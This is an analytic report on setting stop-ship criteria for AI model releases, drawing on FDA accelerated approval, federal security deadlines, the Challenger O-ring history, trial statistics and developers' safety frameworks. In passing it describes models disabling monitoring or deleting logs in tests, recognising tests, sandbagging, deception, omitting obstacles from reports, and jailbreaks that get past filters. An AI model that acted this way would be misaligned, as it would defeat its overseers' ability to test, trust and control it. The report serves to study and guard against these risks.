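Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's cancer centre, took a strict view of the new power. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reported that he would refuse accelerated approval if the confirmatory trial wasn't under way, even for a product that had shown safety and efficacy. The agency's written policy is more flexible. The FDA published *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) as a draft with non-binding recommendations, and had not finalised it by May 2026.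 The law firm Akin Gump notes in *FDA announces draft guidance on accelerated approval* that the FDA may sometimes want every patient enrolled before approval, but may make exceptions, for instance for some rare diseases where companies struggle to start a trial.

Early results look good. In 2023, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 11 novel products, and Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* found that only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no confirmatory trial under way or completed. The sample is small, and the agency had begun to demand early trials from some companies before the law passed. Still, the requirement is simple to check on approval day, because a company can't easily claim to have started a trial when it hasn't.

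Withdrawals have also become faster. RAPS reported that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2023. Most of that period came before the law, so other factors must have contributed. The FDA first used its new powers in February 2024 to withdraw Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma.

More withdrawals followed in 2026. Tazverik lost its accelerated approval in June, six years after receiving it. On 30 September the FDA withdrew one approved use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca, after a trial failed to show that patients lived longer. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) notes that a second use, as maintenance treatment alongside another drug, remains approved. The agency could withdraw one use without taking the drug away from patients who receive it for the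 other.

Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found from records that many studies the FDA wanted after approving drugs and medical devices were still behind schedule or overdue. Starting a trial before approval doesn't guarantee its completion either. In August 2026 the FDA approved Replimune's skin cancer drug Tudriqev with a confirmatory trial already running. The company expects complete survival data in 2030 but expects its cash to last only into early 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune’s First Commercial Drug Arrives*. Replimune may well finish the trial, since it can sell the drug and raise more money, but the trial now depends on how well the business does.

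### Which parts of drug approval suit AI

An AI developer could adopt the "under way" rule without any new law. In the invented case, the reviewer would accept retraining as a deferred mitigation only if the run had started before the 15th, with computers reserved and staff assigned until it finished. The stricter version, which requires every patient to be enrolled, would correspond to requiring that the retrained model already exist and need only testing.

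The FDA's power to withdraw approval is harder to copy. The agency had already approved the drug, and a company cannot sell a drug if the FDA refuses or withdraws approval. Most AI releases require no such permission. When the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 out of service in June 2026, it had no approval to withdraw and used export controls.

A drug also contains the same molecule in its fifth year on sale as in its first, so the results of a slow trial still apply to it. By contrast, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after twelve weeks. A two-year study of Fable 5 would have ended long after most users had moved on, and the researchers would then have had to argue that the result applied to later models. AI developers therefore need evidence much sooner and have to repeat the important tests on each version.

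The strongest argument for accelerated approval also applies only weakly to AI. A patient with advanced lung cancer and no good treatment may die during a delay, and can decide with a doctor whether to risk a drug that might not work. In the invented case, the customers could keep using the old model for another six weeks. The companies whose networks attackers might enter have no say in the launch. Some AI releases may offer benefits as urgent as a cancer drug's, but the developer would have to show that for the model in question.

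### Federal computer systems with known flaws

US federal agencies regularly run computer systems with known weaknesses. Before a system goes into use, a senior official signs an *authorisation to operate*, accepting the residual risk on the agency's behalf. Staff list the remaining weaknesses in a *plan of action and milestones*, with the work needed, the people responsible and the planned dates. The official can sign while items on the list are still open.

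A release review needs this kind of record, and most published AI documents lack it. But an agency that misses a date can often set a new one. The official could withdraw the authorisation, but that might shut down a service people rely on, so the threat is weak for an ordinary item. Copying only the record's format would therefore help an AI company organise its list of promises without giving it a stronger reason to keep them.

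The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. Under a directive CISA issued in 2021, civilian agencies must repair each flaw by a date listed in the catalogue, usually within weeks. If they can't, they must take the affected product off their networks. The team responsible for the repair therefore doesn't choose the deadline, and it knows beforehand what happens if it misses it. Fixed dates make late repairs easy to count, but this doesn't show that agencies repair flaws faster.

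CISA's method works best on faults that a scan can find. The software's maker publishes a patch, and an inspector can check which version a machine is running. An AI developer usually has to invent the repair, and no version number can show whether a model will still help with a break-in when a user rewords the request. CISA also waits for evidence that attackers are using a flaw before listing it, which keeps the list short enough for agencies to manage. An AI developer that waited for similar evidence would act far too late if its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

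### The Space Shuttle's launch constraint

Each of the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets was made of steel segments, with a nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas, the second as a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

Engineers knew about the weakness years before the accident. In a 1977 test, the joints between segments opened slightly under pressure when they should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that the backup ring couldn't be relied on once the joint had opened, so a single failure could destroy the shuttle, but the flights continued. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced what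 happened next.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage in both the segment joints and the nozzle joint | Called it acceptable |
| January 1985 | At 53°F, gas had got past main rings and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Called it acceptable |
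| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, changed a leak test and kept flying |
| October 1985 | More damage in the nozzle joint, and gas past a ring in a segment joint | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |

Managers based their 1984 decision on an analysis that put the worst possible damage to a ring at 0.090 inches. In a laboratory, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. The damage from April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Managers also kept citing the backup ring as a reason to fly after Marshall had formally ruled that they couldn't count on it.

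The *launch constraint* that followed was NASA's version of a stop-ship criterion. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, an open problem of the most serious kinds blocked launches until engineers had solved it or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the next flight. The second condition was much easier to meet. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint in July 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row. The problem report justified the first waiver, according to hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, by citing a leak test and an experiment in which rings had survived 0.125 inches of erosion, although the main ring had lost more than that in April.

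People at NASA and Thiokol didn't agree on what a constraint required. Mulloy testified that it meant he had to "address" the problem at the review before each flight. When Rogers asked whether that meant "think about it", Mulloy said it meant presenting data to show that the latest damage was still within their experience. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, thought a launch couldn't proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. He hadn't realised this problem had a formal constraint.

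NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, but it didn't. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the six waivers. They had heard about the damaged rings, though. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters in detail, calling the seals critical but concluding that it was safe to keep flying.

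Before Challenger launched, the constraint disappeared from the list of open problems. In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months, so Thiokol asked to close this one, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, someone entered the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error and that he had rejected the request. But the quality staff who alerted reviewers to open problems worked from that list, so they did not alert them to this one. NASA launched Challenger on 28 January without any record of a seventh waiver.

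Meanwhile, the repair itself was behind schedule. Marshall had wanted tests of the putty that protected the rings by 30 May 1984, and its staff were still complaining in March 1985 that Thiokol hadn't acted. A Thiokol team set up in August 1985 to redesign the seals had only eight to ten committed engineers. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began his October report with "HELP!" and wrote that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". The unfinished repair never delayed a launch, because managers could waive the constraint before each flight.

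The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Managers reviewing past flights looked only at those with damaged O-rings, which had flown in both warm and cold weather, so temperature seemed not to matter. Including the flights without damage would have shown that O-rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle launched on 28 January at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Someone reviewing an AI model who reads only incident reports, and not records of ordinary use, could similarly misjudge when the model is likely to fail.

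Enforcing the constraint narrowly might not have saved Challenger, because it covered the nozzle joint and the joint that failed was one between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction for one joint hadn't made him doubt the similar prediction for the other. He replied that damage to a backup ring was new and had seemed more serious. The same question applies when an AI developer patches the prompts in a complaint but not similar ones.

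### Normalization of deviance

The commission concluded that NASA had accepted growing risk apparently because it "got away with it last time". That phrase suggests deliberate gambling, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the pattern as the *normalization of deviance*. People see something unexpected, examine it, find a reason to accept it, and then treat the accepted level as normal. They compare any new damage with what they accepted before. Each step can be small and sensible, but after several years the organisation tolerates problems it would not have accepted at the start.

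She describes three kinds of warning that NASA's engineers misread. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, so a repair seemed to have worked. Some looked weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, because the damage appeared so often that it began to seem normal for the machine.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the commission's report had made NASA's managers look "amoral, calculating". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of testing this by studying the three most controversial rule violations in depth. She found that the waivers had followed NASA's formal procedures. Mulloy was allowed to waive the constraint, and he gave reasons for doing so.

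Testimony from Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer and one of the sharpest internal critics, partly supports her. He had warned in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, but he told the commission that one test result had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", so even he had accepted the problem up to a point. But not everyone had: Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more rocket motors until the seals were fixed, although he admitted that he hadn't told the right people. Marshall also broke a reporting rule by failing to pass on the constraint, so it is difficult to say that it was following normal procedure.

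The two explanations lead to different remedies. If managers had knowingly gambled, NASA could replace them and tighten its rules. It did much of this after Challenger, moving out the managers responsible and changing its reviews. The commission also wanted an independent safety office with direct authority, but NASA's local safety offices still depended for funding on the activities they were supposed to check. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven after foam struck the wing. Managers had also come to accept foam strikes over many flights. This suggests that changing the managers wasn't enough, though one repetition doesn't prove Vaughan right.

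Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle launches without a disaster. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The record was therefore compatible with a risk that hardly anyone would have knowingly accepted. An AI developer that has released five models without a catastrophe has even less evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, particularly because each model can do more than the last.

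A developer drifts in the way Vaughan describes when it accepts each model for being about as safe as the last. Anthropic's use of Fable 5 to help justify Opus 5 could have had this effect if the company hadn't later revised the older rating. Reviewers can guard against this drift by comparing every model with both its predecessor and the limit they set before the first exception.

NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, so engineers could measure how close an O-ring had come to failing. AI developers lack this advantage for hidden misuse, because they rarely find out how close a user came to building a weapon. For faults that appear in ordinary conversations, however, they get far more experience from a week of use than NASA got from all its flights. They can also release a hosted model to a thousand people first, whereas NASA had to launch with seven people on board or call off the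 flight.

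## Stop-ship criteria and the evidence they need

NASA's launch constraint allowed a flight if managers had "sufficient rationale", and they waived it six times in a row. An AI developer that wants its own rule to hold as a launch date approaches has to write it more tightly. A stop-ship criterion needs five parts:

1. An observable condition, which two people reading the same test results would judge the same way.
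2. A date. The company writes the condition down before it knows the results.
3. Refusal as the default. If nobody can show that the model passes, the launch waits.
4. A named person who applies the rule.
5. A stated cure, so that engineers know what would lift the refusal.

Under the rule in the invented case, no model ships while more than one in a hundred attempts to get help with a network break-in succeed. The rule has a condition and a date, but it doesn't name a decision-maker or mention a retest. A fuller version might read: "The company will not release a model to the public unless a test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in a hundred attempts to get help with a network break-in succeed. The head of safety decides whether a test has shown this. After a failure, a new version must pass the same test with prompts its developers haven't seen."

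The word "unless" matters because a rule that stopped a launch only when a test found too many successful attempts would let the company comply by never running the test.

The rule "safeguards must be sufficient" sets no threshold, so the company can decide what "sufficient" means after seeing the test result. In the invented case, the head of product can argue that a filter that stops nine attempts in ten is sufficient, and the tester can cite the same result to argue that it isn't. Engineers can't tell whether a filter that stops 95 per cent would be enough. If the two sides are still arguing on the 15th, the launch will probably go ahead, because the company has fixed only the launch date.

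AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes much the same complaint about the April 2025 text. It calls the new framework clearly better than the old one, but says the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Judgement is still useful, because numerical criteria don't cover faults that nobody foresaw. It becomes a problem when an executive can use it to pass a model that has failed a test. A company can avoid this by letting reviewers refuse a release on judgement alone, but letting nobody use judgement to override a refusal triggered by a test.

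### Grounds for refusing a release

The most common stop-ship criterion in safety frameworks is that a model has reached a capability threshold without the matching safeguards. For example, a company might write that a model able to break into a well-defended network unaided can't ship until its filter, identity checks and account monitoring have each passed a test. To find out what a model can do, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings, because testers could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability.

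A stop-ship criterion is easier to check if it sets a limit on a measured failure rate. The one-in-a-hundred rule does this, and a company can write similar rules for its safeguards, such as requiring a monitor to catch at least 95 of every 100 breaches that testers stage. In its framework, OpenAI suggests having testers train or imitate a hostile AI agent to see whether monitors catch it. OpenAI asks for "a high recall rate", meaning that the monitors should miss few breaches, but gives no figure.

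A regression is a change for the worse from the previous model. The company could refuse to release any model that helps with break-ins significantly more often than its predecessor on the same prompts. Small regressions take a lot of testing to find. If the old model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the new one on 1.5 per cent, testers need about 6,100 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The company also needs a fixed limit, or it could gradually accept more risk, as NASA did.

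A release should also wait if a required test is unfinished or invalid. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed. Some of those evaluations also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The missing techniques matter more here than the delay, because a test without them can make a dangerous model look safe. A stop-ship criterion would list the required techniques in advance and treat any test that omits them as invalid.

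Some findings are serious because nobody can explain them. If a model switches off its monitoring during a test without permission, the company could refuse to release it until engineers have either reproduced the behaviour and found the cause, or installed a control that works whatever the cause is. A result far outside the predicted range should be treated the same way, as NASA should have treated the O-ring damage of April 1985.

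Finally, the company refuses a release that depends on a deferred mitigation if the fix has no owner, no deadline or no automatic restriction if the deadline is missed. The restriction must take effect without a new decision. In the invented case, engineers could set the model's coding tools to switch off on the 18th of the following month unless the head of safety confirms that the retrained version works. An executive who forgot about the fix would then lose a feature, whereas forgetting normally has no consequences for them.

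### What the companies' policies require

Developers revise their policies often. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and 2025 editions for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Developer | What triggers the rule | What the policy then requires | How the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; at Critical, also during development | Judgement, informed by test scores |
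| Anthropic | Known or novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, or automated research | A "strong argument" against catastrophic harm, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Mostly judgement; the research threshold includes numbers |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | A safety case that a company governance body finds adequate before general release | Judgement |
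| Meta | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, or help that uniquely enables one | No release in the first case and no further development in the second, until mitigations reduce the risk | Judgement, with refusal as the default |
| xAI | Answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted requests, or lies in at least half the cases of a test called MASK | No deployment under its acceptance criteria | Measurement |

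OpenAI defines its capability thresholds in words. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Experts could disagree about what counts as "meaningful", "many" or "hardened", and OpenAI's indicative test scores don't resolve those disagreements.

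The framework is firmer at the Critical level, where OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it could lift the halt by writing a weak one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still citing the existing one when it placed Astra at that level.

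OpenAI's most measurable threshold is for AI that improves AI. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep up that pace for several months. As examples, the framework gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 for a generation, and four weeks for the faster pace. An outsider with access to the company's records could check this fairly well. But OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. The framework therefore adds an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to define.

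Anthropic has a similar but more quantitative threshold. In version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in pace and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Anthropic defines doubling as making two normal years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally triple in effect over a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold. The baseline has to cover at least three generations of models. A reviewer could check those figures, but would still have to judge whether automation or a larger staff caused the change.

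These definitions took several attempts. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take that to mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it clarified the wording in April. The difference is large, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. A company that discovered such an ambiguity during a release review would be tempted to choose the reading that allowed the release.

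In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a specialist whom only a few hundred people in the world could replace. Evaluators can therefore compare the model with such a specialist, although they can't safely test the whole process of making one of these weapons.

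None of this bars Anthropic from releasing a model. The company says every developer should meet the "strong argument" standard, but that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. It does expect to meet the standard continuously for known weapons, but doesn't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy included a promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate mitigations in place.

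Meta's 2025 wording has a clearer default than either of these, because a model at its "high" level does not ship until mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate". But assigning a level requires judging how much help counts as significant.

xAI's 2025 framework is the most measurable of the five, and it shows that a number can also be a poor limit. A model that answered 4 per cent of restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, would pass. If attempts were independent, a user who tried ten times would succeed about a third of the time. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure, and a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass that as well. Neither limit had anything to do with the sexualised pictures of real people that Grok later produced. An observable condition therefore makes a rule enforceable, but the company still has to choose the right thing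 to measure and a limit that would protect people.

### How many clean trials a limit needs

Testers who find no failures in 100 attempts have not shown that the failure rate is zero. They can work out how high it might still be. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

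(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small rate, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The true failure rate could therefore still be almost 3 per cent after the 100 clean attempts.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
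| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a model that fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts would have only a one in twenty chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. It doesn't mean that a model with 2,995 clean trials has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers then need around 4,740 trials to support a limit of 0.1 per cent. They also have to fix the number of trials beforehand and report all of them. If a model fails at exactly 0.1 per cent and the company repeats the 2,995-trial test without changing the model, each run has a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one such result is about 40 per cent. A launch document that reported only that run would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

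When there are thousands of trials, another AI model will usually decide which answers count as failures, and it will make mistakes. If this grader recognises only four in five failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.125 per cent on the failure rate, which is too high to meet the limit. The company can estimate the grader's error rate by having experts check a sample, which should include some known failures.

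### Repeated prompts and attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that each trial gives new information, but trials in a test set often don't. A team might write 30 requests for help with a break-in and have a program reword each one 100 times, which makes 3,000 trials. If the model treats all 100 versions of a request the same way, the team has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

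Real cases fall in between. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 to 1. With 100 versions and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 trials count as about 144 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 2 per cent. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. They would have to take it from earlier models or from tests that did produce failures, and choose a high value if they were unsure.

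Attackers are a more serious problem, because the bound describes prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and attackers choose prompts that work. Suppose only one wording in 10,000 gets past the filter. A company could easily run 3,000 trials without a failure. Once an attacker finds that wording, it may work every time, and other people can copy it from a forum. The average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from these users, so the company needs to know how much effort it takes to find a bypass.

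OpenAI's framework lists several possible measures of this kind, including how often testers succeed relative to the resources they use and how quickly the company patches a newly discovered jailbreak, but it sets no required levels. A company could write a criterion in these terms, for example that ten outside teams, each with 200 hours and a cash reward, must all fail to find a bypass that works across many harmful requests.

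Even that evidence is weaker than it seems. If ten independent teams all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that another such team succeeds is 26 per cent. The bound would fall to 1 per cent if 300 teams all failed, but hardly any company could hire that many for each release.

Automated attacks could help with the numbers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The company built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Bounty hunters are a sensible benchmark because they adapt and have a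 reason to succeed. The comparison is less informative about a government's hackers, and Anthropic expected that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate.

### One release, from refusal to launch

Suppose the company in the invented case adopted all six grounds for refusal in the spring. On the 13th, two days before the launch, the head of safety reviews them.

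| Ground | What the evidence shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached without safeguards | The model can break into well-defended networks; the required filter, identity checks and account monitoring are all running | Passes |
| Failure rate above the limit | One attempt in ten gets through; the limit is one in a hundred | Refuse |
| Regression | The previous model, released before the rule existed, let through 12 attempts in a hundred | Passes |
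| Test unfinished or invalid | Experts have yet to grade 40 of 200 answers in the biology test | Refuse |
| Serious finding without an explanation | The model deleted a log during testing; engineers reproduced this and traced it to a badly written test instruction | Passes |
| Incomplete deferred mitigation | Retraining has an owner, a date and an automatic loss of coding tools | Passes |

The experts finish grading on the 14th and find nothing worrying, which removes one reason to refuse the launch. The failure rate, however, is still above the limit of one in a hundred. The head of product points out, correctly, that the new model does better than the old one, that every required safeguard is running, and that the retraining plan is complete. The head of safety still refuses the public release because none of this brings the failure rate within the limit.

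In the spring, the company had also written an exception that let it give a model to vetted security firms while the failure rate was too high, as long as it logged their use and could cut off any of them. The head of safety lets 40 firms start on the 15th. This is a risk acceptance, which someone has to sign, rather than a waiver, because the criterion covers only public release. An exception invented on the 14th would have been much harder to distinguish from an excuse.

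The retrained version is ready on the 18th of the following month. Testers who didn't work on the retraining make 1,500 new attempts, and 6 succeed, a rate of 0.4 per cent. The upper bound is about 0.8 per cent if the attempts are independent, so the model meets the limit. Nine successes would have delayed the launch further, because the upper bound would have been slightly above 1 per cent, even though the rate would have been only 0.6 per cent. The team repeats the other checks on the retrained version, and the company launches on the 21st, about five weeks late.

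### What each mistake costs

The head of safety can err by stopping a harmless release or by allowing a harmful one. Suppose the five-week delay would cost the company $40 million, and a wave of break-ins would cost its victims $2 billion. If the delay would prevent the break-ins, stopping the release is worthwhile whenever their probability is above 2 per cent, since 2 per cent of $2 billion is $40 million.

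If the company itself expects to lose only $100 million in fines and business after a wave of break-ins, delaying saves it money only when the probability is above 40 per cent. Between 2 and 40 per cent, launching benefits the company but leaves society as a whole worse off. These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever outsiders bear most of the damage. It is a strong reason to set the limit before the company knows what a particular delay would cost.

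A wrongful stop loses the developer sales and delays security teams that would have used the model to repair their own networks. Some of those teams may suffer a break-in that the model could have prevented. Frequent false alarms also lead managers to expect a waiver. If a rule stops several harmless models in a row, managers will pay less attention to the next refusal, even when it is right.

Running more trials can reduce wrongful stops without loosening the limit. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and a model fails only once in 10,000 attempts. If the rule requires 3,000 trials without a failure, this model has a 26 per cent chance of being stopped by bad luck. A rule that allows up to three failures in 7,800 trials gives the same protection against a model that fails at the limit, but has less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping the safer model. A company that complains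 about overcautious rules can therefore often pay for more trials instead of seeking a looser limit.

### Are the tests good enough for hard limits?

Critics of hard limits argue that AI tests are too weak to decide a release. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, then behave differently with real users. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August 2026 Risk Report, warning that such awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

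More trials don't solve the problem of models recognising tests. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests. Only the other 600 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Testers may not know which 600 those are. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and so score below a capability threshold it had crossed.

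The thresholds are also hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In its policy, the company explains that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A precise limit on a poor test might do harm, because executives could cite a pass and stop looking for risks.

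A proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shows how difficult it is to find a better measure. They want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To set the levels, they favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. A company can fix a perplexity limit beforehand, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without coming closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

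These are good reasons to distrust a pass, but they don't justify releasing a model when the test is inconclusive. A company that doesn't know whether its model can help someone build a weapon lacks the evidence it needs to release it. Supporters of hard limits therefore argue that missing evidence should bar the release, which is why the rule in the invented case uses the word "unless".

OpenAI has already accepted part of this argument. Under its framework, if a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI is to find a test that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar reasoning about Astra. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason to act more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

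Anthropic chose a milder response to its doubts about automated research. It didn't treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold, but it had promised to write a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The uncertainty therefore led to more documentation but didn't affect whether the model could ship. That may be reasonable when other evidence suggests a low risk, but it gives the company less reason to improve the test, because an unclear result only requires it to write a report.

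The best argument for counting missing evidence against a release is probably the incentive it creates. A company that can release a model after an inconclusive test benefits from keeping the test vague, but if that result delays the launch, the product team has a reason to pay for a better test and start it months earlier. Anthropic's inconclusive test of influence campaigns would be an obvious one to spend that money on.

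Taken literally, however, the principle would stop every release, since nobody can rule out every harm. A company has to limit it to severe harms and a list of tests agreed beforehand, and define what makes each test valid. For tests of behaviour, the definition could require testers to check the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and to run some trials that closely copy real use. If the company can't yet build a valid version of a test on the list, it can restrict access or remove the function concerned until it can. OpenAI concedes that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. A developer may therefore have to keep some models in limited release for a long time, and its competitors may not do the same.

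## Releases that were stopped and releases that went ahead

Most release reviews never become public, because a company that blocks an unannounced launch doesn't have to explain the decision. For eight decisions between 2022 and 2026, outsiders know at least part of what the developer found, who objected, whether the company had set a criterion beforehand, and what it decided.

| Release | What the developer found | Who objected | Criterion fixed beforehand? | Decision |
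|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nothing public before the test | Nobody in time | Yes: approval by a joint safety board | Went ahead without approval |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but behaviour that felt slightly off | Some expert testers | No | Released, then rolled back |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Possibly "High" cyber ability | A watchdog, after release | Yes, but with disputed wording | Released |
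| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong cyber ability | Nobody publicly before launch | Not for cyberattacks | Limited to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | "Critical" cyber ability | OpenAI's own evaluators raised the alarm | Yes, in words | Delayed, then released with limits |
| A Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Not public | Not public | Delayed |
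| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and overstepping than in GPT-6 Astra | Researchers who tested it | An unpublished "bar" | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Nobody publicly | Not public | Released |

### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, months before OpenAI released the model. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such uses, but Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

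OpenAI's directors also learned late that the approval was missing. According to Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman didn't mention it during a six-hour board meeting, and an employee told one of the directors about it in a hallway afterward.

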